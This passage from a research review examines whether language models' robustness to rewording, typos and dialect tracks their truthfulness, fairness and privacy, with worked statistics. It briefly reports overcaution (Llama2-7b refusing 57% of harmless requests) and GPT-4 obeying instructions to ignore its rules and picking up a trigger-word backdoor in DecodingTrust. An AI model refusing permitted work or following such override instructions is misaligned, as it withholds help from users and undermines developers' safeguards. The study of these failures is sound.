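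The models gave women and men different advice on priorities as well as salary. When Born and colleagues had the models rank 25 employment terms by priority, the odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, while the odds for stock options were 0.6 times as high. The gender differences also correlated, with a magnitude of 0.71, with the views of 500 American adults on which terms suit a breadwinner and which suit a caregiver. If the models learned this pattern from their training data, this stereotype is as well learned and as stable as a familiar fact.

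The measured size of a bias may change with the prompt even when its direction doesn't. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models act as hiring managers and set pay. For LLaMA 7B and Mistral, the percentage pay gap between men and women was about twice as large when pronouns conveyed gender as when names did. Prompts designed to reduce the bias didn't work consistently across models.

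All of these experiments compared recommended amounts, so they can't show whether fairer recommendations had steadier token probabilities. Sorokovikova and colleagues used token probabilities in a side test on Llama-3.1-8B. When they chose each quiz answer by the probability of its text instead of letting the model write it, accuracy differed less between personas. But there was little bias to find in the quiz, and they compared accuracy rather than the probabilities themselves.

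### Rewording the bias test

Many fairness scores come from fixed sets of questions, so the scores may reflect the wording of the test as much as the model. *BiAxisBias* (2026) checked this with five equivalent wordings of each question. In 17% of 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the model's answer changed at least once.

Some of those changes were due to chance. On a matched set of 320 combinations, the answer changed in 10.5% of cases on average across three different wordings, and in 6.3% when the identical question was asked three times. So rewording added about 4 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 7.5). Overall bias scores varied more than one might expect from this. The gap between a model's highest and lowest score across the five wordings was 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B and 14 for Llama-3 70B. The models' ranking mostly held, and the changes were mainly in the middle of the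 ranking and under one of the wordings.

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, reached a harsher conclusion. They changed only how the prompt presented the answer choices (for example with letters, numbers or bullet points) and whether the model had to answer before or after giving its reasons. They ran each of the 22 resulting formats five times on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used two question sets. BBQ tests whether models rely on stereotypes when a description either settles the answer or leaves it open, and Difference-Awareness tests whether models recognise when treating groups differently is justified.

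Within each model and topic, format explained a median of 55% and 61% of the variation in the two BBQ scores, and 90% and 85% in the two Difference-Awareness scores. With 22 formats and five runs of each, random variation alone would give about 19%. The only other source of variation in each calculation was the randomness of repeated runs. A share of 90% therefore means that format affects scores much more than rerunning the test does, but not necessarily more than the choice of model does.

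Absolute changes show the size of the problem better than ratios do. BBQ scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 the fairest. On questions about physical appearance, GLM 4.7 Flash scored 0.122 in one format and −0.002 in another. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 57-fold difference and a reversal of direction, but the ratio is so large mainly because the second score is close to zero. A tester using the first format would report a modest bias, and one using the second would report none.

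They also show four topics on which models moved through the full range of rankings as the format changed. This seems to conflict with the mostly stable rankings in *BiAxisBias*. One likely reason is that *BiAxisBias* ranked models on combined scores, in which the effects of wording on individual questions partly cancel. Changing the answer format may also affect models more than paraphrasing does.

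A model could have a consistent bias even if its questionnaire scores are unstable, because the questionnaire may measure that bias badly. Tang and colleagues also had two copies of a model discuss each question, gave one copy a demographic identity, and measured how often each gave way to the other. Across 8 million conversations, they found patterns of unequal treatment that were specific to each model and recurred on different sets of questions.

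*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) comes closest to measuring fairness and token-level robustness on the same responses. Some of its bias scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to gendered completions, and it also tracks entropy, or how evenly the model divides its probability between them. Both the scores and the entropy changed considerably after minimal edits to the prompt. Flan-T5-xxl's score on one test fell from 0.80 to 0.19 even though the options stayed the same. Token probabilities in bias tests can therefore change easily, but testing whether robustness goes together with fairness would require comparing the bias of the responses whose probabilities moved least with the bias of those whose probabilities moved most.

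Scores could also be unstable because developers train their models on published fairness tests, which would make a model look unbiased only in the exact wording of the test. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked two commercial models for this, using a test that asks models to rate places on topics such as how smart the residents are. It tried four rewordings on 500 locations. Neither model was less biased in the original wording, so there was no sign of such training.

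GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate did change. When the prompt identified places by their coordinates and asked about intelligence, the model refused 10% of the time with the original wording and 61% of the time when the rating scale was reversed. A refusal contains no biased rating, so a model's apparent fairness can depend on which wording the tester chooses and how the tester counts refusals.

### Typos, grammar and film recommendations

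The name-swap experiments and the rewording experiments each test one half of the comparison. *PARSE*, a master's thesis from York University in Toronto, combines several kinds of change (Lacalamita, 2026). Its system alters a prompt's grammar, spelling or dialect and compares each new output with the output for the original prompt. The grammatical edits follow rules, such as dropping "is" from "she is happy". The six kinds of typographical edit include doubled letters, misplaced spaces and scrambled letters within words.

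Lacalamita tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-7B, all small or old by the standards of 2026. In the first case study, he asked the models for ten film recommendations, using 200 requests, each with 127 combinations of grammatical edits and six typographical variants. For each list, he calculated the films' average IMDb rating, on a ten-point scale. He also repeated the original requests ten times at temperature zero to see how much the lists varied by chance.

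| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.2 | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical variation between identical requests | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Change in rating from grammatical edits | −0.01 to +0.01 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.03 to −0.02 |
| Change from misplaced spaces | +0.03 | +0.63 | +0.33 |
| Change from scrambled letters | +0.04 | +0.36 | +0.23 |

Grammatical edits changed the ratings about as much as repeating the request did. Misplaced spaces and scrambled letters had far larger effects on the two open models, but these are severe changes. The scrambling affects every word of four or more letters, while robustness tests usually involve only occasional typos.

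GPT-4o-mini's recommendations changed even though it looks robust in this table. With misplaced spaces in the prompt, the films it recommended had about 16% more votes on IMDb than before, which means they were better known. Llama's had about five times as many votes as before. No edit produced a significant shift towards more obscure films in any model. Lacalamita suggests that a model falls back on safe, popular choices when it can't clearly identify the user's preferences. If so, users who type badly get less personal recommendations and probably won't notice.

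The film study also contains a small fairness test. Each request began with the user's mood and a first name associated with one of eight countries. Lacalamita ran 117 tests of whether the effect of typos on recommendations differed by country, gender or mood. Three were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about six. The typos therefore seem to have affected the groups about equally. These tests don't show whether the names themselves changed the recommendations.

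### Dialect and judgements about privacy

Privacy failures in language models include repeating personal data memorised in training, passing on details that someone disclosed in a conversation, and misjudging when sharing information is appropriate. Lacalamita's second case study concerns the last of these. It draws on contextual integrity, a theory that judges each flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what it contains and under what conditions it is shared.

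The models rated 1,411 education scenarios from 1 (strongly unacceptable) to 5 (strongly acceptable). In one scenario, a student's classmates share the student's attendance record with the university librarian if the student is performing poorly. Besides grammatical and typographical edits, this study used versions in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Gen Z slang, Indian English and Chinese. The table gives the share of ratings that changed and the average shift. A negative shift means that the model became stricter.

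| Change to the scenario | GPT-4o-mini: ratings changed | Average shift | Llama 3.2: ratings changed | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical edits | 7–13% | −0.05 to +0.06 | 10–28% | −0.06 to +0.44 |
| Doubled letters | 12% | +0.02 | 45% | −0.63 |
| Misplaced spaces | 43% | −0.40 | 91% | −2.13 |
| Indian English | 31% | +0.23 | 40% | +0.35 |
| AAVE | 42% | −0.67 | 79% | −1.40 |
| Gen Z slang | 48% | −0.51 | 79% | −1.43 |
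| Chinese | 51% | −0.76 | 85% | −1.90 |

DeepSeek-7B also became stricter under most changes, but it gave a usable rating for only 207 of the original scenarios, so its results are much less certain.

These shifts are large, but a stricter rating isn't necessarily a better one. Contextual integrity treats some sharing as proper, so a model that objects to a teacher informing a student's adviser is making a mistake too. Lacalamita compared each rating with the model's own rating of the original scenario, which measures how stable a model's privacy judgements are but not how good they are. He repeated identical prompts only in the film study, so some of the changes after grammatical edits, which were the smallest, may be due to chance.

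Another problem with the dialect results is that the rewrites may not keep the meaning. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and its Gen Z version turned the librarian into a "book guru" and "share" into "spill the tea on". That phrase means to gossip, so a stricter rating is arguably the right response. The AAVE versions may have similar flaws. When a rule only dropped "is", a well-known feature of AAVE, Llama's ratings became 0.44 points more lenient, but the full AAVE rewrite made them 1.40 points stricter. Lacalamita treats the dialect results as an upper limit on the effect of style and does not claim that real speakers would get such different ratings.

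Dialect matters for the broader claim because it is both a way of wording a request and a sign of who is asking. If a model changes its answer when the same request is written in AAVE, it fails both a robustness test and a fairness test.

Unequal robustness is another way for a model to be unfair. Even if a model treated clean prompts in every dialect alike, typos might do more damage in some dialects than in others. PARSE allows a rough check, because Lacalamita added the same kind of typo to the standard version of each scenario and to its dialect versions. This is how often Llama 3.2 failed to give a usable rating:

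| Version of the scenario | Without typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 0% | 19% |
| AAVE | 1% | 45% |
| Indian English | 1% | 45% |
| Gen Z slang | 5% | 61% |

Typos and dialect together caused more failures than either did alone. In 625 of the 1,411 scenarios, Llama rated the AAVE version but refused to rate it once it contained typos. If the rewrites resemble real AAVE, a person who writes in AAVE and makes typos would therefore get much less reliable service than someone who makes as many typos in standard English.

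GPT-4o-mini always gave a usable rating in these conditions, but typos lowered its average rating by 0.23 points in standard English, 0.38 in AAVE, 0.54 in Indian English and 0.63 in Gen Z slang. Llama's average rating, by contrast, fell most in standard English. Llama's result is hard to interpret because its averages leave out the many scenarios it refused to rate, and its ratings of the AAVE and Gen Z versions were already low and had less room to fall.

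Training may contribute to the inequality. Lacalamita cites an experiment by Ryan and colleagues in which models predicted the intent of American, Nigerian and Indian speakers of English. Training on human preferences improved performance overall, but it helped most with American English, which widened the gap between dialects from about 1% to as much as 17%.

Across the three models in PARSE, stability under typos and stability under dialect went together to some extent. GPT-4o-mini changed its privacy ratings least under both, and Llama changed them more. The model version of the claim predicts this, if treating dialects alike counts as fairness. But three models is a very small sample, and GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage on dialect prompts it wrote itself. It is also probably the most capable of the three, which could explain both results.

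Lacalamita recorded only the final ratings, so his results can't show how far the token probabilities moved. He leaves it to future work to test whether typos that create more unfamiliar tokens cause larger shifts.

### Memorised text and details from a conversation

Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the start of a training document and checking whether it continues the text word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes looser versions that accept a close match or measure how likely the text is to appear in several attempts. These tests usually cover training text in general, and only part of that text is personal data.

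*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) ran about 1,000 such prompts ten times each. A model called Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens in 2.2% of all runs. Only 3.1% of the prompts produced the text at least once, and those did so in about seven runs out of ten. If every prompt had had the same chance, about 20% would have produced it at least once. Memorisation was therefore concentrated in a small number of passages.

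Most of those passages appeared many times in the training data. Comma reproduced 0.9% of the passages that occurred once and 48.5% of those that occurred at least ten times, although only 26 passages occurred that often. The rates for OLMo 3, another open model, were 0.2% and 2.8%. This supports the earlier suspicion that stability partly reflects repetition in the training data, whether the repeated text is a useful fact or something private.

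Whether these results support the claim depends on what the tester compares between runs. If the tester compares the text of the answers, stability is a sign of a leak, because memorised passages are identical each time while other continuations usually vary. If the tester records only whether a leak occurred, the prompts that never leaked are perfectly stable and those that leaked in seven runs out of ten are not, so stability is a sign of privacy. Also, the experiment measured variation between runs of the same prompt, so it doesn't show how often a leak would still occur if the prompt were reworded.

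*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) examines a question closer to rewording, whether memorisation depends on the text around a passage, by measuring the probability that the model assigns to the memorised continuation. This measure suits the claim well because it describes both the model's token-level behaviour and its tendency to leak. A steady probability could still mean either a serious leak or none, depending on whether it is high or low. Changing the surrounding text is a broader change than adding a typo or a synonym, so the results would not carry over directly to ordinary rewording.

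Tests of memorisation also need a control, because a model can produce a passage it never saw in training if the prompt contains it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B Instruct with prompts that already contained the passage it was supposed to produce. The test used 3,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data and 3,000 that were too recent to be in it. The model behaved the same way on both sets, so reproducing a passage was not evidence of memorisation. Testers who reword a prompt need to watch for the same effect, because a new wording that reveals more of the passage will make the model appear to leak more.

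A model can still breach privacy by repeating what is in its prompt if the prompt includes something a person disclosed in confidence. Suppose an assistant that manages a shared calendar learns that Maria has a hospital appointment, and a colleague later asks why she is away. A paired-prompt test would word the colleague's question in many ways and count how often the assistant mentions the hospital. It would also need questions from people entitled to know, such as Maria herself, because an assistant that never mentions the appointment would be stable but no use to them.

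Neither PARSE nor the memorisation studies test this behaviour. PARSE's ratings can't replace such a test, because a model may rate a disclosure as unacceptable and still disclose the information.

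## Comparisons of scores across models

Testing whether more robust models also score higher on truthfulness, fairness and privacy requires scores for many models on all four. Several benchmarks publish such scores, but nearly all of them measure robustness by comparing finished answers, not token probabilities.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues compared the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 was more robust on most tests, including those with deliberately altered text and unfamiliar styles such as Shakespearean English. When the prompt contained misleading examples, GPT-4 was less likely to pick up false patterns from them but more likely to learn a "backdoor", a trigger word that makes the model give a wrong answer.

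GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 when given malicious instructions. It produced more toxic text when told to ignore its usual rules, and it agreed with stereotypes more often when told to be biased. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 follows misleading instructions more precisely. If so, understanding instructions better could make a model both more robust to odd wording and easier to misuse.

A comparison of two models can show that robustness and other dimensions sometimes come apart, but not how often they do.

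### Rank correlations from TrustLLM

Sun and colleagues published scores for 16 models from 2023, enough to calculate correlations. The correlations below are calculated from their tables and do not appear in their paper.

The best available robustness score measures how stable a model's answers are when the prompt changes. Sun and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a travel plan to Hawaii, and altered each in 11 ways, including typos, synonyms, stray web addresses and formatting symbols. They then measured how similar the embeddings of the answers were before and after the changes.

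One of the truthfulness tests uses 209 questions that each contain a false claim. For example, a question might be "The Atlantic is the largest ocean. How deep is it?" The score is the share of false claims that the model corrects.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the order of the models on two tests. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then:

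ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

| Model | Answer stability | Rank | False claims corrected | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70b | 97.64% | 1 | 79.4% | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| ChatGPT | 97.42% | 2 | 70.8% | 6 | 16 |
| Llama2-7b | 96.68% | 3 | 71.8% | 5 | 4 |
| Llama2-13b | 96.48% | 4 | 78.0% | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 96.36% | 5 | 81.3% | 1 | 16 |
| Vicuna-13b | 96.01% | 6 | 66.5% | 8 | 4 |
| Vicuna-33b | 95.97% | 7 | 69.9% | 7 | 0 |
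| Mistral-7b | 95.76% | 8 | 42.6% | 12 | 16 |
| PaLM 2 | 95.41% | 9 | 27.3% | 15 | 36 |
| WizardLM-13b | 95.02% | 10 | 79.4% | 2.5 | 56.25 |
| ChatGLM2 | 94.37% | 11 | 34.9% | 14 | 9 |
| Koala-13b | 94.05% | 12 | 43.5% | 11 | 1 |
| Baichuan-13b | 93.99% | 13 | 44.0% | 10 | 9 |
| Oasst-12b | 93.68% | 14 | 22.1% | 16 | 4 |
| ERNIE | 90.99% | 15 | 40.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Vicuna-7b | 88.77% | 16 | 46.9% | 9 | 49 |

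The last column adds up to 226.5, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 226.5) ÷ (16 × 255) = 0.67. More stable models tended to correct more false claims, which is consistent with the model version of the claim.

The same calculation works for the other tests. The next table also includes a second robustness score, resistance to altered text. It is based on how often a model's correct answers in four language-understanding tasks became wrong after the text was altered. The two robustness scores have a correlation of 0.55.

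| Dimension | Test | Correlation with answer stability | Correlation with resistance to altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Correcting false claims in questions | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Truthfulness | Avoiding or detecting made-up claims (average of four tests) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Fairness | Disagreeing with stereotypes | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Fairness | Recognising stereotypes | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Fairness | Predicting salaries without regard to sex | −0.49 | −0.17 |
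| Fairness | Predicting salaries without regard to race | −0.04 | −0.42 |
| Privacy | Agreeing with people about how private information may be used | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Privacy | Refusing requests for private information | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Privacy | Refusing to answer in a test for leaked company emails | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The privacy figures are less precise than the others because they come from a summary chart that gives only the top eight places on each test. The calculation treats the other eight models as tied. The table leaves out the tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One of these tests measures whether a model's answer stays the same when the user states the opposite preference, so it is partly a measure of stability.

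Fourteen of the 18 correlations are positive, which gives the model version some support. But with 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only four do. The 18 correlations also reuse the same models and scores, so they aren't 18 separate pieces of evidence.

The correlation between answer stability and truthfulness depends heavily on the truthfulness test used. It is 0.67 on one test and 0.16 on the other. The two tests have a correlation of −0.13 with each other, so a model's skill at correcting users evidently does little to predict its skill at avoiding or detecting made-up claims, and no robustness score could correlate strongly with both tests.

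The fairness tests give even more conflicting results. In the salary test, the model predicts a person's salary range, and the score measures whether the prediction depends on sex or race. The score is a p-value, so a model that guesses at random will usually look fair. Sun and colleagues suspect that Oasst-12b did best because its predictions were little better than guesses. The negative correlations with this test may therefore show only that weak models were both unstable and bad at predicting salaries. The stereotype recognition test has the opposite problem, because it rewards language comprehension as well as fairness.

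A single model can also have a large effect on a correlation. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, ranked second to last for answer stability but tied for second at disagreeing with stereotypes. Without ERNIE, the correlation between those two scores rises from 0.48 to 0.70.

Llama2-7b shows that a model can be robust without being accurate. It had the best score for resistance to altered text, losing only 7% of its correct answers. But in two of the four tasks, altering the text did not change its accuracy (46% and 25%) or make any of its correct answers wrong. A model that gave the same answer to nearly every question would produce this pattern.

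### Accuracy and consistency

Other benchmarks measure only accuracy and consistency, but more thoroughly. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tested nine open models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and 01.AI, with 7 to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model every question with ten differently worded instructions and counted how many pairs of answers agreed. They excluded one instruction from the analysis because it greatly reduced every model's accuracy.

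On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each, Llama-3.1 405B had both the highest average accuracy (72.8%) and the highest consistency (79.8%). Mistral Nemo 12B was lowest on both, with 41.0% and 46.7%. The correlation between accuracy and consistency across the nine models, calculated from the published table, is 0.98.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when errors are scattered over ten options, two answers will usually agree only if both are right. Exam accuracy is also a standard measure of capability, so the result can't show that consistent models are more truthful than equally capable but less consistent ones. Models with similar consistency can also differ in accuracy. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B had consistency scores of 70.8% and 72.0%, but the newer model was 6.6 percentage points more accurate.

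The correlation between accuracy and consistency also depends on the kind of consistency measured. Nalbandyan and colleagues repeated the test with a fixed instruction and five random samples at a temperature of 0.7. Qwen-2 7B was then the most consistent of the nine models, with 92.5% of pairs agreeing, although its accuracy was 44.6%. When the instructions varied, its consistency was 49.1%. Across all nine models, the correlation between accuracy and consistency under sampling was 0.56, but it would have been 0.91 without Qwen-2 7B.

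*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that robustness mostly follows from being good at a task. The study tested nine models on six question sets, ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive to graduate-level science. Each model answered 100 questions per set in 24 versions, which differed in wording, worked examples, temperature or added noise. A question counted as robust only if all 24 answers were equivalent.

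Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.96. Each data point is one model on one question set, so the correlation could be high simply because every model is accurate and consistent on film reviews and neither on graduate science. The result therefore mostly shows that models answer easy tasks consistently, and it gives little support to the model version of the claim.

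Models with similar accuracy on the same question set could differ widely in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within 1 percentage point of each other in performance, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider such differences modest compared with the overall trend, but they are the relevant evidence for the version of the claim that compares models.

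Models were also far more consistent than a simple chance calculation predicts. On film reviews, every model was 95% to 97% accurate. If each answer had the same independent chance of being right, all 24 answers would agree on only 33% to 54% of reviews, but they agreed on 81% to 94%. Consistency also rises when errors are concentrated on a few questions, as the agreement formula showed, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that accurate models have an additional stabilising ability.

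### Separating robustness from capability

Differences in capability are the main alternative explanation for a correlation across models. The partial correlation tests for this by predicting each score from capability, subtracting the predictions, and correlating the remainders.

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured the entropy of next-token probabilities in eight open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as the models processed ordinary prompts. Low entropy means the model usually puts most of the probability on a few tokens. This token-level measure describes a model's confidence for one wording of a prompt, but it doesn't show how much the probabilities change when the wording changes.

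Models with lower entropy were more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.80 (p = 0.017), but it weakened to −0.29 (p = 0.48) after controlling for model size.

The formula for partial correlation shows how this can happen. Entropy had a correlation of −0.85 with the logarithm of model size. Suppose that accuracy on TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.85 with size, an assumed figure. Then:

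partial correlation = [−0.80 − (−0.85 × 0.85)] ÷ √[(1 − 0.85²) × (1 − 0.85²)] = −0.0775 ÷ 0.2775 = −0.28

Size alone would produce a correlation of about −0.72, close to the published −0.80, which leaves little for entropy to explain. But this doesn't prove that entropy is irrelevant. Size accounts for about 72% of the variation in entropy, so eight models provide very little information about the effect of entropy at a fixed size.

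The TrustLLM scores allow a similar check, because they include each model's accuracy on the original versions of the four language-understanding tasks, which is a rough measure of capability. This accuracy has a correlation of 0.23 with answer stability, 0.06 with correcting false claims and 0.38 with disagreeing with stereotypes. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between stability and correcting false claims stays at 0.67, and the correlation between stability and disagreeing with stereotypes falls from 0.48 to 0.44.

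This seems to rule out capability as the explanation, but the measure of capability is poor. For example, it ranks Llama2-7b last of the 16 models, perhaps because the model repeated the same answers.

Controlling for a noisy measure of capability removes too little of capability's influence. In the earlier example, robustness and truthfulness each have a correlation of 0.8 with capability and are otherwise unrelated, so their correlation with each other is 0.64. If half the variation in the capability score is noise, its correlation with each of the other two scores falls to about 0.57. The partial correlation between robustness and truthfulness is then 0.47 instead of zero, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a real link between the two.

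In Huang and colleagues' TrustGen evaluation, more useful models were not reliably better at privacy. So if capability alone linked robustness to the other traits, robustness should correlate much more with truthfulness than with privacy. The TrustLLM correlations don't clearly show that pattern. They range from 0.08 to 0.67 for truthfulness and from 0.12 to 0.50 for privacy.

A developer's training choices are another possible shared cause. Meta gave the three Llama 2 models extensive safety training. They ranked first, third and fourth for answer stability, and all three were among the top six at correcting false claims and disagreeing with stereotypes. Without these models, the correlation of stability with correcting false claims falls from 0.67 to 0.55, and with disagreeing with stereotypes from 0.48 to 0.35.

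That training also made the models overcautious. Llama2-7b refused 57% of a set of harmless requests. Frequent refusals can raise a model's privacy score without improving its judgement about which information is private. A correlation between robustness and privacy could therefore partly reflect how readily each developer's models refuse.

### Evidence from newer models

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight much newer models on analysing spreadsheets and other data files. Its robustness test changes the files in ways that should not affect the answer, such as reordering rows, converting units or splitting one table into several. It uses only questions that the model got right with the original file, and measures how often a change makes the answer wrong.

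The reliability test uses questions that have been made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary column or adding conflicting values. A reliable model should refuse to answer or ask for clarification. Full refusals score 1 and partial ones 0.5. The test is related to truthfulness because an unsupported figure presented as a result is likely to mislead the user.

| Model | Reliability score | Rank | Correct answers lost after harmless changes | Rank |
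|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2% | 1 | 13.2% | 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.9% | 2 | 11.7% | 3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 13.6% | 3 | 9.1% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 4 | 13.2% | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.1% | 5 | 10.6% | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5% | 6 | 37.0% | 8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 7.0% | 7 | 12.0% | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.0% | 8 | 16.8% | 7 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first for reliability but sixth for robustness. Shi and colleagues conclude that the two properties are not interchangeable. The rank correlation between them, calculated from the table, is 0.36, so the models' rankings agree only slightly.

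Together, the two tests cover both halves of the fair test described earlier, in which a good model keeps its answer when a change is harmless and abandons it when the evidence is gone. The newer models were much better at the first. Claude-Sonnet-5 lost only 9% of its correct answers after harmless changes. But many of the models still answered confidently when they should have refused, and even GPT-5.5 gave no valid refusal to about two-thirds of the unanswerable questions. Conflicting evidence was the hardest to notice, with an average score of 0.5%, compared with 16.5% for missing information.

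Another study of fairly recent models found almost no correlation, but its measures are less directly related to the claim. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a questionnaire about moral judgements as 100 different characters. The models rated 30 items from 0 to 5, ten times for each character.

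In this study, moral robustness is how consistently a model gives the same rating when it plays the same character, and moral susceptibility is how much its average ratings differ between characters. The correlation between them was 0.03 (p = 0.91). The prompt for a given character and question never changed, so robustness here means stability under repeated sampling. Susceptibility isn't a defect, because a model playing a priest and then a soldier should give different answers. The result shows that two kinds of stability can be unrelated, but it doesn't test truthfulness, fairness or privacy.

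### How little a small sample can show

Even a well-measured correlation is uncertain when it comes from a few models. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. The usual method first converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly constant:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

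If the correlation across 16 independent models is 0.5, z is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.277. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 0.006 to 1.093. This converts back to correlations of about 0.01 to 0.80, so the true relationship could be anywhere from almost absent to very strong.

The same method gives approximate intervals for four of the correlations in this section:

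| Comparison | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stability and correcting false claims (Sun and colleagues) | 16 | 0.67 | 0.26 to 0.87 |
| Moral robustness and susceptibility (Costa and colleagues) | 15 | 0.03 | −0.49 to 0.53 |
| Reliability and robustness in data analysis (Shi and colleagues) | 8 | 0.36 | −0.46 to 0.85 |
| Entropy and TruthfulQA, controlling for size (Chakraborty and colleagues) | 8 | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.59 |

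Only the first interval excludes zero. Its correlation, 0.67, is the highest of the nine that involve answer stability, and the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. The correlation of 0.03 is only weak evidence that there is no relationship, because the data would also fit a true correlation as high as 0.5.

A study needs about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation (80% power) if the true correlation is 0.5, and about 85 if it is 0.3. None of these studies comes close to 85.

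Related models add less evidence to a comparison than independent ones. Half of the 16 models in TrustLLM are Meta's Llama models or models that other groups built on them (Vicuna, Koala and WizardLM). Costa and colleagues found that model family explained 96% of the variation in moral robustness (measured on a logarithmic scale), so a second Claude or Llama model added little new information about moral robustness.

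A rough rule shows the cost. Suppose n models come in families of m, and let a and b be the correlations between members of the same family on the two scores. Then:

effective number of models = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × a × b]

With 16 models in four families of four, and a and b both 0.8, the effective number of models is 16 ÷ 2.92, or about 5.5. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then have an interval of about −0.60 to 0.95. If family members resemble each other on only one of the two scores, either a or b is zero, and the effective number under this rule stays at 16.

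Noisy benchmarks make real correlations look weaker. The reliability of a score, in the statistical sense, is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same models. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the two scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the expected correlation is:

0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32

Detecting a correlation of 0.32 takes about 73 models instead of 29. Some fairness scores changed with the answer format, which suggests that such noise can be considerable. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between their models' reliability rankings on two sets of data files, which is fairly good for a benchmark. More questions, wordings and repeated runs would reduce the noise, but they can't make up for having only eight models.

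## Experiments that change the model

Comparisons between models leave much unexplained, because two models usually differ in size, training data and developer as well as in robustness. Testing one model before and after changing it removes most of these differences. If a retrained copy of a model is more or less truthful than the original, the model's size and original training data can't be the reason, because both copies share them.

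The alteration can still mislead, because it rarely changes robustness alone. Extra training may also teach the model new facts or make it refuse more often. It may even damage the model so badly that it gives every question the same answer, which would make it perfectly robust. This is why the fair test described earlier includes a second copy, or control, trained without the robustness goal. If T is truthfulness, then:

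effect of the robustness goal = (T after − T before, robustness-trained copy) − (T after − T before, control copy)

If truthfulness rises from 60% to 66% in the robustness-trained copy and from 60% to 65% in a control copy trained without the robustness goal, that goal accounts for only 1 of the 6 percentage points. Few published experiments have such a control. Most change the model for another purpose, such as making it more helpful or cheaper to run, and robustness changes as a side effect.

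### Robustness at each stage of training

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses to prompts. The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers use their choices to train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

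Wang et al. compared models from different stages of training with a test called TREvaL. They chose 1,000 open questions, which have no single right answer, and altered 10%, 20% or 33% of each one by misspelling words, swapping them or replacing them with synonyms. A reward model scored the answers to the original and altered questions, and they measured robustness by the percentage drop in the average score. Because this measure depends on the quality of answers, an answer that changes completely but is just as good does not count against the model.

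The table gives the results from the 2023 version of the paper. The points lost are calculated from its published scores.

| Model | Latest stage | Score on original questions | Points lost on altered questions | Percentage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Pretraining | 22.6 | 1.8 | 7.81% |
| Alpaca-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 37.2 | 2.9 | 7.80% |
| Beaver-7B | RLHF | 43.2 | 4.7 | 10.98% |
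| Llama2-7B | Pretraining | 50.2 | 2.4 | 4.89% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | RLHF | 60.8 | 3.3 | 5.41% |

Wang et al.'s 2025 journal version repeats the conclusion that robustness tends to decrease with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The 2023 percentages don't support this for supervised fine-tuning, because Llama-7B and Alpaca-7B lost almost the same share of their scores. The evidence on RLHF is stronger. Beaver lost more than Alpaca in all nine combinations of perturbation type and strength, both in points and as a percentage.

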